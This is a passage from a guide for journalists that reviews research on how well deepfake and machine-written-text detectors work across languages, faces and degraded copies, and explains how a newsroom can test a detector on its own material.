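In the earlier example of 1,000 items, 50 of them synthetic, a detector with those rates would catch 12 fakes and wrongly flag about 10 genuine items, so 56% of its flags would be right. Among the 140 items left after tracing, 40 of them synthetic, it would catch about 10 fakes and wrongly flag one genuine item. Its flags would be worth acting on, but it would miss 30 fakes, so a result of "no AI detected" would be almost no evidence that an item is genuine.

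Detectors trained on old data do worse on video from newer generators. For *DF26* (2026), Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues selected 271 real clips of people speaking in public and had seven video models released between July 2025 and March 2026 produce matching scenes. They then tested nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The detectors' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 on a recent set of face swaps and talking faces, but from 0.44 to 0.70 on the new clips. The two temporal detectors did worse on commercial video models than on open ones. Human viewers, who saw the clips without sound, correctly identified 52.6% of the fakes and 76% of the real videos.

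DF26 shows how detectors perform once they are no longer retrained, so it doesn't measure what a regularly updated commercial tool can do. Miyachi and Uys compared successive versions of their own detector on material from generators that were new to the oldest version. For video, the AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.94 across versions. A newsroom should therefore ask a supplier when it last retrained the tool and on which generators' output.

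### A test set with real newsroom cases

Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS built a deepfake detection benchmark to cover as many generators as possible (Roca, Postiglione et al., 2026, *The Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS Benchmark for Deepfake Detection*, IEEE Intelligent Systems, vol. 41). It contains more than 50,000 generated items, along with real cases from journalists and human rights defenders. The first version had 250 images from each of 43 generators, ten videos from each of 27, and 40,000 audio clips, made from 10,000 recordings in one clean and three distorted versions each (Roca, Postiglione et al., 2025, *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics*). The spoken sentences came from VCTK, an English collection, so the audio part can't test detectors on other languages. Microsoft dates the latest update to spring 2026.

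The real cases came through WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force. Its experts labelled each one as likely manipulated, likely authentic or unresolved. They attributed the unresolved cases to low quality, heavy compression and gaps in language or context. A tool's confident verdict on one of these cases would deserve suspicion.

The generated items include no real media, so they can't be used to measure a detector's false-positive rate, and the same is true of the 66-language speech corpus of Borodin and colleagues. The developers advise buyers not to judge detectors by this benchmark, because they can't stop suppliers from training on it. It is mainly useful in research, for finding which generators a detector misses.

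### Copies and cameras

Poor copy quality is the best-supported explanation for the 2024 failures. Miyachi and Uys tested their detector on 1.4 million images from Sumsub, an identity-checking company, with the same fakes appearing in several conditions. The AUROC was 0.94 on the original images, 0.86 after JPEG compression and 0.80 after downscaling.

Chen and Xu (2026), in *LADDER*, did a similar test with lip-sync video, comparing three detectors on clips of different quality. Xception and LIPINC-V2 analyse pixels. LADDER, their own detector, uses only the positions of 64 points around the mouth. They ran LIPINC-V2 on only some of the degraded versions, and the table gives AUROCs for six conditions that all three detectors faced:

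| Condition | Xception | LIPINC-V2 | LADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, light compression | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Heavy compression | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Downscaled by a factor of four | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Strong blur | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Strong low light | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Strong noise | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The detector that did best on clean video did worst in low light. Blur destroys the fine texture that a pixel detector needs, but software can still find the lips. Heavy compression and noise hurt all three detectors, because they also disturb the measured lip movements. Chen and Xu added one kind of damage at a time to decent footage. A clip filmed at night on a cheap phone and forwarded through several groups would have most of these problems at once, and the detectors would probably do worse on it than in any row of the table.

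Detectors are less accurate on degraded files, which affects newsrooms in poorer countries more if their material arrives mainly through messaging apps and older phones. Getting the original file may therefore improve accuracy more than switching to a better detector.

### Lip movements and language

Lip-sync detection is the visual check that ought to depend most on language, since languages differ in their sounds and in how the mouth moves to make them. LADDER shows how hard the effect is to isolate. For each lip point, it records the vertical position y in every frame of a one-second window. The difference between neighbouring frames gives the speed, and repeating the subtraction gives the acceleration and then the jerk, or how abruptly the acceleration changes. The software measures how much each of these varies (its standard deviation, σ) and compares it with the variation in position:

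slope(k) = log σ(k-th difference of y) − log σ(y), for k = 1, 2, 3

Some generators move the mouth more than real speakers do, and others move it less. IP-LAP moved it only 69% as much, but small jitters between frames remained, so the movement was too jerky for its size. For all five generators that Chen and Xu tested, the ratio of jerk to movement was 3% to 38% higher than in real video.

They then applied the detector to PolyGlotFake, a collection of lip-synced video in seven languages. Its accuracy varied by language, but much of the variation came from frame rates. The share of clips at 30 frames per second was 36 percentage points higher for real videos than for fakes in French, but 77 points higher for fakes in Russian. Frame rate affects every difference between frames, so without adjustment the detector's scores for each language depended partly on video settings. Converting all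 the clips to 25 frames per second reduced the correlation between this frame-rate gap and the trained detector's score from 0.69 to 0.22. Without checking the files, a researcher could easily have mistaken this effect for a language bias.

After the conversion, the AUROC ranged from 0.80 for Russian to 0.96 for Japanese, with Arabic at 0.81 and English at 0.87. But when Chen and Xu kept the threshold that had flagged 1% of genuine videos in the training data, the detector flagged between 35% and 78% of genuine videos across the seven languages, including English. Since the false-positive rate was at least 35% even for English, the change of language can't be the whole cause, and the new source of footage must have mattered too.

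The researchers used 20 genuine videos per language to calculate the average and standard deviation of genuine scores in each language, then set the threshold the same number of standard deviations above the average as before. False-positive rates fell to 3.5% or less, but the detector then missed many fakes. In a separate test, after they reset the threshold with 50 genuine videos, the detector caught only 13% of the fakes from one generator and 2% of those from IP-LAP.

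*BabelFake* (2026), the most controlled comparison of languages, finds smaller effects. Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach recorded 496 consenting volunteers in English, German, Italian, French and Spanish, then used the same generators to make about 380,000 fakes of them. No language was consistently harder for detectors. SpeechForensics, the best detector overall, had an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.84 in all five. Another detector scored 0.79 in English and 0.70 in French after training on one collection, but 0.73 and 0.76 after training on another, so which language it handled better depended on the training data. All five are European languages with plenty of data. *Tell me Habibi, is it Real or Fake?* (2025) introduces a test set in which speakers switch between Arabic and English, a common habit that single-language collections leave out.

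Whether the voice was real or cloned mattered more than the language. When Segna and colleagues fitted generated lips to a genuine recording instead of a cloned voice, the AUROC of SpeechForensics fell from 0.82 to 0.49 for one lip-sync program and from 0.67 to 0.44 for another. Fluent speakers of the language also did worse with real voices, accepting 67% of the first program's fakes compared with 27% when the voice was cloned, though only 30 clips had real voices. Someone with a genuine leaked phone call could use it to make a fake video of the speaker, and a speech detector would correctly find nothing wrong with the sound.

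Dubbing causes the opposite problem. If a broadcaster dubs a president's speech into Hausa, the lips no longer match the words, so a detector that relies on that match may flag a genuine video. Chandra and colleagues count dubbed videos as real, and they list confusing dubbing with lip-sync as a common error among their trained labellers. The best check is to find the undubbed original. Lip evidence may also be becoming less useful in general. In *FairTalking-Bench*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 ready-made detectors on recent talking-head fakes, and the two that focus on lips had AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.47.

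Even after retraining on part of Deepfake-Eval-2024, image detectors were 9% less accurate on pictures with text on top, as many political images on WhatsApp have. The researchers did not compare scripts, so this result doesn't show whether Amharic or Bengali captions cause more errors than English ones. Misspelled or impossible words inside a scene are also a sign of AI generation, and a colleague who reads the script can spot them better than most software.

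In a rough comparison using audio from the same collection, retrained speech detectors were about 7% less accurate on clips in other languages than on English ones, but 18% less accurate on clips with background music.

### Whose faces

A detector trained mostly on Western faces may well make more errors on other faces, as the 2024 reports held, but the measured gaps are mostly modest. In BabelFake, SpeechForensics had an AUROC of 0.81 for white participants and 0.75 for everyone else, the largest gap for any detector. Most gaps were under 0.04. Only 28% of the volunteers were not white, and the comparison puts Black, Asian and mixed-race people in one group, which could hide a larger gap for any of them. Chandra and colleagues found no significant difference by skin colour among images, but their detectors did little better than guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

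Wu and colleagues built their collection to answer this question. It has 2,964 real and 23,712 fake videos, divided equally among Asian, white, Black and Indian faces and balanced by sex and age. They trained four detectors twice, once on a balanced selection and once on an unbalanced one of the same size. Balanced training reduced an index of how far false-positive rates differ between groups by 18% to 52%. It also caught more fakes, with one detector's catch rate rising from 68% to 90% at a threshold that flagged one genuine video in a thousand. The mix of faces in the training data therefore matters, and a supplier can change it.

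These figures are less reassuring because the people in the main collection's fakes are not the people in its real videos, so a detector can score well by learning which faces belong to which group. When the researchers made fakes of the same people who appeared in the real videos, the AUROC of the four detectors fell from over 0.99 to between 0.39 and 0.58. It stayed that low with 126 new volunteers. Deepfakes of a politician present the same problem, since plenty of genuine footage shows the same face. If faces like the politician's appeared mostly in the fake training examples, a detector might also flag the genuine footage, much as speech detectors can treat an unfamiliar language as a sign of synthesis.

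For Indian faces there is a small direct test. Dubey and Tyagi (2025), in *Are Detectors Fair to Indian IP-AIGC?*, tried two detectors on ordinary face fakes and on pictures in which ChatGPT or Gemini had kept the person but changed the clothes, lighting or background. They then gave both detectors extra training on Indian faces and ran them on the edited pictures again. The figures are AUROCs:

| Detector | Ordinary fakes | ChatGPT and Gemini edits | The same edits after extra training |
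|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| AIDE | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.56 |

The test had no comparison group of other faces, so it can't show bias against Indians. The two detectors failed on opposite kinds of fake, which suggests that the type of manipulation mattered more than the faces. The extra training raised Effort's AUROC from 0.74 to 0.94 on new clips from one of the collections used in that training, but it made both detectors nearly useless on the edits. The training fakes came from other generators, and the detectors had probably learned the marks those generators leave. When a supplier says its tool was trained on local faces, a newsroom should ask which generators made the training fakes and whether the tool has been tested on any others.

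## Judging whether a text was written by a machine

Suppose the candidate's withdrawal had arrived as a typed message instead of a voice note. There would be no picture or sound to examine. A watermark would help only if the message had been generated with a tool that adds one, and even then the message would probably be too short for the watermark to be detected. That leaves the wording, which software can score in two ways.

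### How text detectors work

A predictability scorer runs the text through a language model and measures how well the model could have guessed each word. Chatbots mostly pick likely words, so their text tends to be easy to guess, while people write more erratically. The basic measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log pᵢ)

T is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability that the scoring model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. The perplexity is 2 if the model gave every token a probability of 1/2, and 50 if it gave every token a probability of 1/50. The scorer flags texts with low perplexity.

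Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars are widely used scorers for detecting machine-written text. Fast-DetectGPT compares the words in the text with those a language model would have drawn at random in the same places. Binoculars uses two related models and divides the text's perplexity under the first by the perplexity expected from the second model's predictions, which corrects for unusual topics. Both need a threshold but no training examples.

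A classifier learns from examples instead. Developers take a multilingual language model such as XLM-RoBERTa or mDeBERTa and train it on thousands of texts labelled human or machine until it can tell them apart. Like the speech classifiers, it learns any difference between the two sets, including differences unrelated to who wrote the texts.

### When the scoring model has seen little of the language

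Predictability scoring depends on a model that can predict ordinary writing in the language. A model trained mostly on English predicts Czech or Kazakh poorly. It also breaks unfamiliar words into small fragments, which makes its probabilities less stable. Human and machine texts then both get low predictability scores, which count as a sign of human writing.

La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Luminol-AIDetect*, measured how well detectors work on news articles in 18 languages. Binoculars missed 0.3% of the machine-written articles in English, 24% in Spanish and 76% in German. It missed every one in Arabic, Czech, Hungarian, Russian, Slovak, Slovenian and Ukrainian. Fast-DetectGPT missed 1.7% in English and 58% on average. Neither detector flagged more than 2.3% of the human-written articles in any language, so a newsroom that tried one on Arabic would see it clear almost everything and might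 wrongly conclude that people wrote the articles.

La Cava and Tagarelli use a different signal, the change in a text's perplexity when its sentences are shuffled, which is usually larger for machine text. Their software missed 8.7% of the machine-written articles on average and flagged almost no human ones, but it missed 51% in Slovenian. The 18 languages tested include none from sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia, and the developers say that very short texts remain an open problem.

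In Kazakh, the state language of Kazakhstan, detection depends heavily on the scoring model. Turnitin's AI check covers seven languages and returns no report for others, including Kazakh, and four other well-known vendors do not list it. A vendor that Kazakh universities use advertises detection in Kazakh with false positives cut to 1%. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, tested tools that an institution could download. The test collection has 3,811 human passages from Wikipedia, news sites, other web pages and published student work, all from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and 5,597 passages that nine generators wrote, continued, edited or translated.

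In one experiment the texts and scoring methods stayed the same and only the scoring model changed. Ozaman set each threshold to flag 1% of human passages:

| Scoring model | Binoculars: AUROC | Binoculars: machine text caught | Fast-DetectGPT: AUROC | Fast-DetectGPT: machine text caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.93 | 50% | 0.76 | 11% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.66 | 4% | 0.81 | 17% |
| mGPT-1.3B | 0.73 | 1% | 0.81 | 10% |
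| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 1% | 0.48 | 2% |

With Qwen, both methods did no better than chance. Gemma did much better, perhaps partly because it shares its underlying technology with Google's Gemini models, which wrote much of the test text. Further training on Kazakh raised mGPT's AUROC with Fast-DetectGPT from 0.81 to 0.85, but the share of machine text it caught stayed at about 10%. Even the best combination missed half of the machine-written passages.

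### Five detectors that anyone can download

Most people who search for a free AI-text detector will find a classifier trained on English. Ozaman ran five popular ones on the Kazakh passages at the thresholds they came with. The machine text in the last column comes from four generators:

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Student reports and essays flagged | 50-word human excerpts flagged | Machine text caught |
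|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMR | 81% | 70% | 14% | 52% |
| Desklib | 59% | 80% | 82% | 69% |
| Fakespot | 26% | 33% | 88% | 35% |
| OpenAI's detector for GPT-2, a 2019 model | 12% | 23% | 10% | 20% |
| HC3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The TMR detector flagged human writing more often than machine writing, and the HC3 detector flagged nothing. If 5% of the texts were machine-written, 93% of Fakespot's flags and 97% of TMR's would be on human-written texts.

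Resetting the threshold did not help the five detectors tested on Kazakh, though it can help a detector that ranks samples well, as with the Romanian voice clips. With thresholds set to flag 1% of a separate sample of human Kazakh text, none of the five caught more than 1.3% of the machine passages. Four of them flagged between 1.6% and 2.5% of the human test passages, so they were more likely to flag human writing than machine writing, which is worse than guessing at random.

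*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool for journalists that estimates how much of a text is machine-written. Its developers trained the detectors on English, Spanish and Russian and tested them on six related languages, such as Dutch, Ukrainian and Catalan. A newsroom working in Amharic therefore has no error rate for its language.

### Training on the language itself

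Classifiers trained on Kazakh did far better. Ozaman trained XLM-RoBERTa and mDeBERTa on human passages and the output of four generators. Both ranked new texts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998, but at the default threshold XLM-RoBERTa wrongly flagged 9.9% of human passages and mDeBERTa 7.6%. Setting the threshold on 391 human passages held out from training cut mDeBERTa's false flags to 0.8%, and the model still caught 98.8% of passages from the generators it was trained on. Because the threshold was set on so few passages, the true false-flag rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.7%.

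The near-perfect ranking probably overstates the classifiers' ability. A simple formula using 23 surface features, such as punctuation and the spread of sentence lengths, reached an AUROC of 0.979. The human passages are excerpts from published pages and the machine ones are complete short texts, so they differ partly in form. They also differ in their use of digits, which appear in 86% of the human test passages and only 28% of the machine ones. mDeBERTa wrongly flagged 2.4% of the human passages without digits, four times the rate for those with digits. A personal appeal or opinion piece with no numbers may therefore be more likely to be wrongly flagged.

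The classifiers also had trouble detecting text from KazLLM and Sherkala, two models adapted to Kazakh. At the stricter threshold, mDeBERTa caught at least 96.8% of the passages from every global generator, but only 47% from KazLLM and 63% from Sherkala. The samples are small (85 and 75 passages), and both models are smaller than most of the others, so the Kazakh training may not be the cause. Adding output from the two models to the training data raised the catch rates to 77% and 80%, but at the default threshold the new classifier flagged 82% of 50-word human excerpts as machine-written.

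### Short messages and other alphabets

Length was already a problem before that change. When Ozaman cut human passages to their first 50 words, mDeBERTa flagged 24.4% of them as machine-written at the default threshold. This was partly because about 19% of the machine texts in the training data had fewer than 120 words, compared with 0.5% of the human ones, so the classifier had learned to treat short texts as machine-written. Sherkala's texts were the shortest of all, so adding them made the problem much worse.

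The largest Hindi collection, described in *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (Agrahari, Kumar and Singh, 2026), has about a million texts. Eight language models wrote half of them, and most of the rest are altered versions of those. The human texts average 29 words, while the averages for the models range from 115 to 773. A classifier trained on this collection could score well by counting words, and it would then label a short machine-written WhatsApp message as human.

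The same imbalance complicates the detection method that Agrahari and colleagues propose. They use a language model to translate a text into another language and back, then measure how much it has changed, on the theory that a model changes machine-written prose less. They report that this method beat other detectors in Hindi, though the result depends on the translation model. Changing one word alters a much larger share of a 29-word text than of a 700-word one, so length may account for part of the gap.

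Kazakh raises a further problem because it is written in Cyrillic, but Kazakhstan is officially moving to a Latin-based alphabet. Ozaman converted human and machine passages to the new alphabet and ran 20 detectors on them. Seventeen caught at most 0.5% of the machine text, and the other three caught more but also flagged 15% to 85% of the human text. Even in Cyrillic, replacing 10% of the eligible letters with Latin look-alikes cut mDeBERTa's catch rate on machine text from 99% to 63%. A newsroom can't treat such letters as proof of trickery, since 5.2% of the human passages also contain them, perhaps because some keyboards lack the right key.

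Software can undo most of this damage by converting the text back to standard Cyrillic before scoring it. That restored the catch rate to 99% in both tests. The conversion was easy, however, because a program had produced the Latin text by fixed rules. The study did not cover the improvised spellings people use when they type Kazakh, Hausa or Arabic on a phone.

### The repaired detector

Ozaman then combined the repairs into one detector. It converts the script first, and its classifier was trained on some Latin-script text and on human passages cut to the lengths of the machine ones. It uses separate thresholds for short texts and also flags a text when Binoculars, running on Gemma, gives a strong enough score. The combined detector catches a few more passages from the Kazakh-built models, but its catch rate for familiar generators drops from 98.7% to 85.2%.

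| | Original test passages | Separate development passages |
|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| 50-word human excerpts flagged | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Machine text from familiar generators caught | 85% | 89% |
| KazLLM passages caught | 58% | 63% |
| Sherkala passages caught | 65% | 64% |

The second column is included because Ozaman admits to choosing the detector's configuration with the test results in view. Trying several designs and keeping the one that scores best on a test inflates the score on that test. The development passages, which no version had trained on, give a less biased estimate, though there are only 391 human and 249 machine ones. At a 5% base rate, 83% of the detector's flags would be correct based on the test figures, and about 76% based on the development figures for text from familiar generators. Both are far higher than Fakespot's 7%.

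The result is also unstable. Training one version of the classifier three times from different random starting points gave catch rates between 32% and 99.7% at the strict threshold, so the published figures average three runs.

A more basic problem is that many of the human passages were poor samples of human writing. Ozaman, a native speaker, reread a random sample of 52 after the collection was final and accepted only 33. Of the rest, twelve were broken or cut off, five read like machine translation, and two were website clutter or partly Russian. Only 6 of the 13 student reports and essays passed. A page from before ChatGPT can still be the work of an older translation program, and earlier research suggests that much of the web text in smaller languages is. The false-positive rates therefore apply to Kazakh web text as it is found online, not to careful writing. Poor passages don't fully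 explain the public detectors' false positives, since TMR flagged 28 of the 33 accepted passages and Fakespot flagged 9.

### Evidence from other languages

The ranking of the methods holds up elsewhere. Macko and Kopal (2025), in *CEAID*, compared ten detectors on news articles and social media posts in Croatian, Czech, German, Hungarian, Polish, Slovak and Slovenian. Their AUROCs are close to the Kazakh ones:

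| Kind of detector | Kazakh | Seven Central European languages |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the language or its neighbours | 0.998 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Predictability scorer | 0.48–0.93 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Ready-made classifier | 0.29–0.65 | 0.56–0.67 |

A classifier can work on a language that was not in its training data. The best classifier, trained on German, Polish and Hungarian, reached 0.98 in Slovak and 0.96 in Slovenian. Training on two or more languages generally worked better than training on one, but the best and worst combinations were only about three points apart. Posts were harder to classify than news, with a best AUROC of 0.951 compared with 0.995. Most of the generators in the test were from 2023 and 2024, so the classifiers would need retraining before anyone relied on them now.

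In this study, rewording by another language model did not hurt the trained classifiers. Replacing letters with look-alikes lowered the detectors' AUROC by very different amounts: from 0.97 to 0.94 for the largest classifier, from 0.95 to 0.52 for XLM-RoBERTa, and from 0.80 to 0.08 for Fast-DetectGPT, which usually ranked the altered machine texts as more human than the genuine ones.

*IndicDetect* (Devalla, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 84,000 texts in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil. It tests detectors on three problems a newsroom will meet: unfamiliar kinds of text, unfamiliar generators, and machine text that someone has altered. The large version of XLM-RoBERTa averaged an F1 score of 96 out of 100 in Telugu, 93 in Tamil and 85 in Hindi. The best methods without training scored 76 to 78, and a different one led in each language. The method that led in Hindi with 78 scored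 49 in Telugu, so a good result in one Indian language is a poor reason to use a method in another.

The trained model did worst on Hindi, although Hindi has far more digital text than Telugu. On altered Hindi texts, its AUROC was still above 0.99, but its F1 was only 61. The model could rank the texts correctly, but its threshold was in the wrong place. Every text in the collection has at least 400 tokens, so the results don't cover short messages.

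*BLUFF* (Lucas, Murtagh-White and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison, with more than 200,000 samples in 78 or 79 languages (the abstract and the body of the paper disagree). It classes 20 languages as high-resource and the rest as low-resource. Its headline finding is that detectors score up to 25.3 points lower on F1 in the low-resource languages, but that figure comes from one model on a harder task, sorting texts into eight classes by truth and origin. For telling human from machine text, the gap between the two groups ranged from 12.4 points to slightly below zero when classifiers were trained on one set of languages and tested on languages not in their training data. mBERT, for example, scored 87 in the high-resource languages and 80 in the others.

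The gap reversed when the classifiers trained on all the languages together. The best one scored 93 in the low-resource languages and 89 in the high-resource ones. However, it may partly have learned to tell the sources of the texts apart, because the human texts came from fact-checking organisations and the machine texts were based on news articles. African languages are also under-represented among the human texts. General-purpose language models that were asked directly, without training on examples, did little better than chance.

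*Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026) tested three multilingual detectors on machine-written texts about known disinformation narratives, tailored to particular audiences and platforms. The detectors caught about three quarters of the texts on average. The rate for English was close to average at 75%, compared with 72% for Ukrainian and 82% for Hungarian.

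### What a flag says about the truth

As with the voice note, correctly flagging the statement as machine-written doesn't show whether the candidate is withdrawing, because his press officer may have used a chatbot to draft a true statement. A rival's supporter can also type a false one by hand.

Whether a machine wrote a message matters when the message claims to be something a machine could not have written, such as an eyewitness's own account or a letter from 2015, because machine authorship would contradict that claim. It may also help link many accounts that post similar messages. In most other cases, the sender's identity is better evidence.

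Much real text has more than one author. At its stricter threshold, mDeBERTa flagged 82.5% of Kazakh passages in which a person had written about the first 50 words and a model the rest. It flagged only 7.7% of human passages that a model had polished and 7.9% of machine translations from Russian. An editor therefore can't tell from a flag how much of a statement a person wrote. When Lucas and colleagues tested their classifiers on separating human, machine, machine-translated and mixed texts, mBERT scored 81 in the high-resource languages and 57 in the low-resource ones.

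Software that judges truth from wording alone also transfers badly. Lucas and colleagues' best classifiers separated real from fake news with F1 scores above 95 on the team's own collection, but the best score on 28 other collections was 67. The classifiers had probably learned largely what the fakes in the team's collection looked like.

### How much disinformation machines write

In *Beyond speculation*, Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) looked for machine-generated text in social media posts that professional fact-checkers had examined. They counted a post only when one of two multilingual detectors classified it as machine-generated with complete certainty and the other did not rule it out. The share of posts counted rose from 0.93% in 2021 to 1.85% in 2023. It was highest in Polish, at 4.7%, and French, at 4.2%.

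These figures are about as small as the detectors' error rates. On five test collections, the combined method wrongly flagged between 0.25% and 5.8% of human texts. Because at least 93% of the method's flags were right in those tests, the researchers argue that at least 1.7% of the 2023 posts were machine-written. But about half or more of the test texts were machine-written, and a much smaller share of flags is right when only 2% of texts are.

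The 2021 posts are a better check because they predate ChatGPT. If all the flags from that year were false alarms and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, the real increase is about 0.9 percentage points. The method caught only half of the machine texts in a test on social media posts, so the true share for 2023 would be roughly 1.9%. That agrees with the published figure, though the figure is less certain than its two decimal places suggest. Used separately, the two detectors gave minimum estimates as far apart as 1.5% and 15%.

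Differences between languages are even less reliable. One detector flagged more than 10% of human texts in Arabic, German, Italian and Russian, so the researchers had to ignore its high-confidence results in those languages. In a set of Facebook posts about the war in Gaza, the method identified more than 10% of the French posts as machine-written, but under 0.5% of the Arabic, Hebrew and Hindi ones. At least for Arabic, some of that gap must come from excluding the detector's results.

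The data also do not show that false posts are more often machine-written than true ones. The method flagged 1.36% of the posts rated false and 0.76% of those rated true, but the second figure is only six of 786 posts. Macko and colleagues conclude that their results do not show significantly heavier use of language models for disinformation than for legitimate purposes.

The share of web pages with text that AI wrote or edited has grown since 2023. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that it grew faster among English-only pages than among pages without English. In August 2026 the share among bilingual pages was 12.7 percentage points lower than among English-only pages. Some of that difference may come from the detector, because the researchers could check its sensitivity in only some of the other languages, and for those they used text from 2023 generators.

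Even the repaired Kazakh detector would perform poorly for a fact-checker sorting short posts if machine-written posts were as rare as they were in 2023. Of 1,000 posts of 50 words, 20 would be machine-written. The detector would catch 8 of them and wrongly flag about 10 human posts, or 23 by the more cautious estimate. If the share of machine-written posts has since risen to 10%, the detector would catch 41 of 100 and wrongly flag between 9 and 21 human posts, which is good enough to decide what to read first.

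## Testing a detector on local material before relying on it

The error rates for Kazakh text exist only because one researcher collected Kazakh passages and ran the tools on them. For most languages and most kinds of material, nobody has done this, and a good result on other material is a poor substitute for a local test. In *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested a speech detector that combines XLS-R with AASIST and had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.21% on its home benchmark. With the threshold from that benchmark, the detector flagged 78.7% of the genuine speech in In-the-Wild, a collection of clips from the internet, as fake. Both collections are in English, so a change of language can't explain the failure. The EER on the new clips was 11.2%, which on its own would have understated the problem.

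A newsroom can test a detector on its own material with a few hundred clips. The steps below use voice notes as an example, but they apply equally to pictures, video and text.

### Deciding what the tool is for

A newsroom can use a detector to decide which items to examine first, or as evidence in a published verdict. In the first use, a false alarm wastes a few minutes of a reporter's time, and a miss may leave a fake circulating for another day. In a published verdict, a false alarm is more serious than a miss.

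The newsroom should write down the highest false-positive rate it will accept before it runs any test, perhaps 10% for sorting and 1% for publication. Staff who have already seen the results may be tempted to choose whichever threshold makes the tool look useful.

### Collecting clips that match

The genuine clips should resemble the phone-in calls, interviews, rally speeches and voice notes that people send in, and include every language the newsroom covers. Their origin must be certain, so they should come from the newsroom's own recordings, a partner station's archive or people the reporters know. Newsreaders' bulletins are easy to get but would make the tool seem more accurate than it is. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) found that interviews, teleconferences and social media clips were consistently harder for detectors than read or broadcast speech. *Bona fide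 Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025) recommends testing each detector on several kinds of genuine speech for this reason.

The newsroom should make its synthetic clips with more than one of the cloning tools that people in the country can easily get. If no tool supports the language, a voice-conversion program, which puts a new voice on an existing recording, may still work. The 66-language corpus of Borodin and colleagues can supply synthetic clips but no genuine ones. Confirmed fakes from earlier fact-checks are the most realistic, but there will be few of them.

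The genuine and synthetic clips should differ only in how they were made, or the test may measure something else. This happened with ASVspoof 2019, the most widely used speech benchmark of its time, whose genuine clips tended to have longer silences at the start and end than its fakes. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that a small program trained only on the length of the opening silence reached an equal error rate of 15.1%. Pauses still affect an XLS-R detector's results more than frequencies or loudness do, according to *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026).

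The most likely mismatch in a newsroom's test is between genuine voice notes that were forwarded, and therefore compressed, and synthetic clips taken straight from the generator. A detector that treats clean sound as a sign that a clip is fake would then look excellent, and one that treats compression that way would look hopeless. In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), compressing the clips to 12 kilobits per second raised one detector's equal error rate from 0.3% to 8%, but compressing them to 96 hardly changed it. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) found that detection remained limited under Opus, the format of WhatsApp voice notes, even at 256 kilobits per second. But Selvarajan and colleagues found that Opus barely affected the ARCAS model, so only testing a particular tool will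 show how it handles compression.

The real and fake recordings also have to feature the same speakers, because speech detectors, like face detectors, can learn to recognise people instead of fakes, according to *Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection* (2026). If all the fakes in a local test imitate two politicians, the test may show only how the tool scores those two voices.

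The simplest way to build a test set is to pair real recordings with fakes. The newsroom records colleagues and listeners talking freely for a few minutes, clones each voice with the speaker's consent, and generates the same words in the cloned voice. It then sends both versions through the same phones and chat groups. The sentences should be harmless, because test fakes can leak.

At least one of the generators used to make the test clips should add no watermark. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) found that adding a watermark called PerTh to genuine English speech raised a commercial detector's false-positive rate from about 4% to 13%, apparently because the detector had learned to treat the mark as a sign of synthesis. Such a detector may easily catch watermarked test clips but miss an unmarked clone from an open generator.

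### Setting the threshold on one half

The newsroom then splits the clips into two halves by speaker, so that no voice appears in both. It runs the detector on the first half and sorts the scores of the genuine clips. If it will accept a false-positive rate of 1% and has 300 genuine clips in this half, it sets the threshold so that three of them score above it. It then applies the same threshold to the second half and counts the false alarms and the fakes caught. Measuring on the first half would make the tool look more accurate than it is, because the threshold was chosen to suit those clips. If the tool shows only a verdict, the newsroom can't adjust the threshold but can still count the errors.

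*When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026) used this method on face detectors, then swapped the halves and averaged the results to use every recording. With a target of 5%, the measured false-positive rates were between 3.7% and 6.3%, but silent faces still set off more false alarms than speaking ones. As with the watermark thresholds in eleven languages, a good average can hide a bad result for one group, so the newsroom should record its results separately by language, clip length and source.

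A newsroom with few clips can reset a detector's threshold using only the average and spread of its scores on genuine clips, which takes fewer clips than counting false alarms. Chen and Xu did this with their lip-sync detector. With 10 genuine videos per language, the false-positive rate ranged from 0.5% to 7.2%, and with 50 it was at most 2.8%. This method doesn't measure how many fakes the tool still catches.

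The other shortcut is to adjust the scores using unlabelled incoming clips. Zhou and Wang tried seven such corrections. The best one cut the share of genuine speech rejected on the In-the-Wild dataset from 78.7% to 47.3%. On another collection, where 96% of the clips were synthetic, the same correction missed every fake because it assumes roughly equal numbers of genuine and synthetic clips. A newsroom doesn't know the actual proportion in advance, so it still needs to label some local clips.

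### How many clips are enough

Suppose a fact-checking network of five newsrooms collects 600 genuine clips, 120 from each, and holds back 300 for the test. The detector flags none of the 300. This doesn't mean that the false-positive rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n independent clips is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of:

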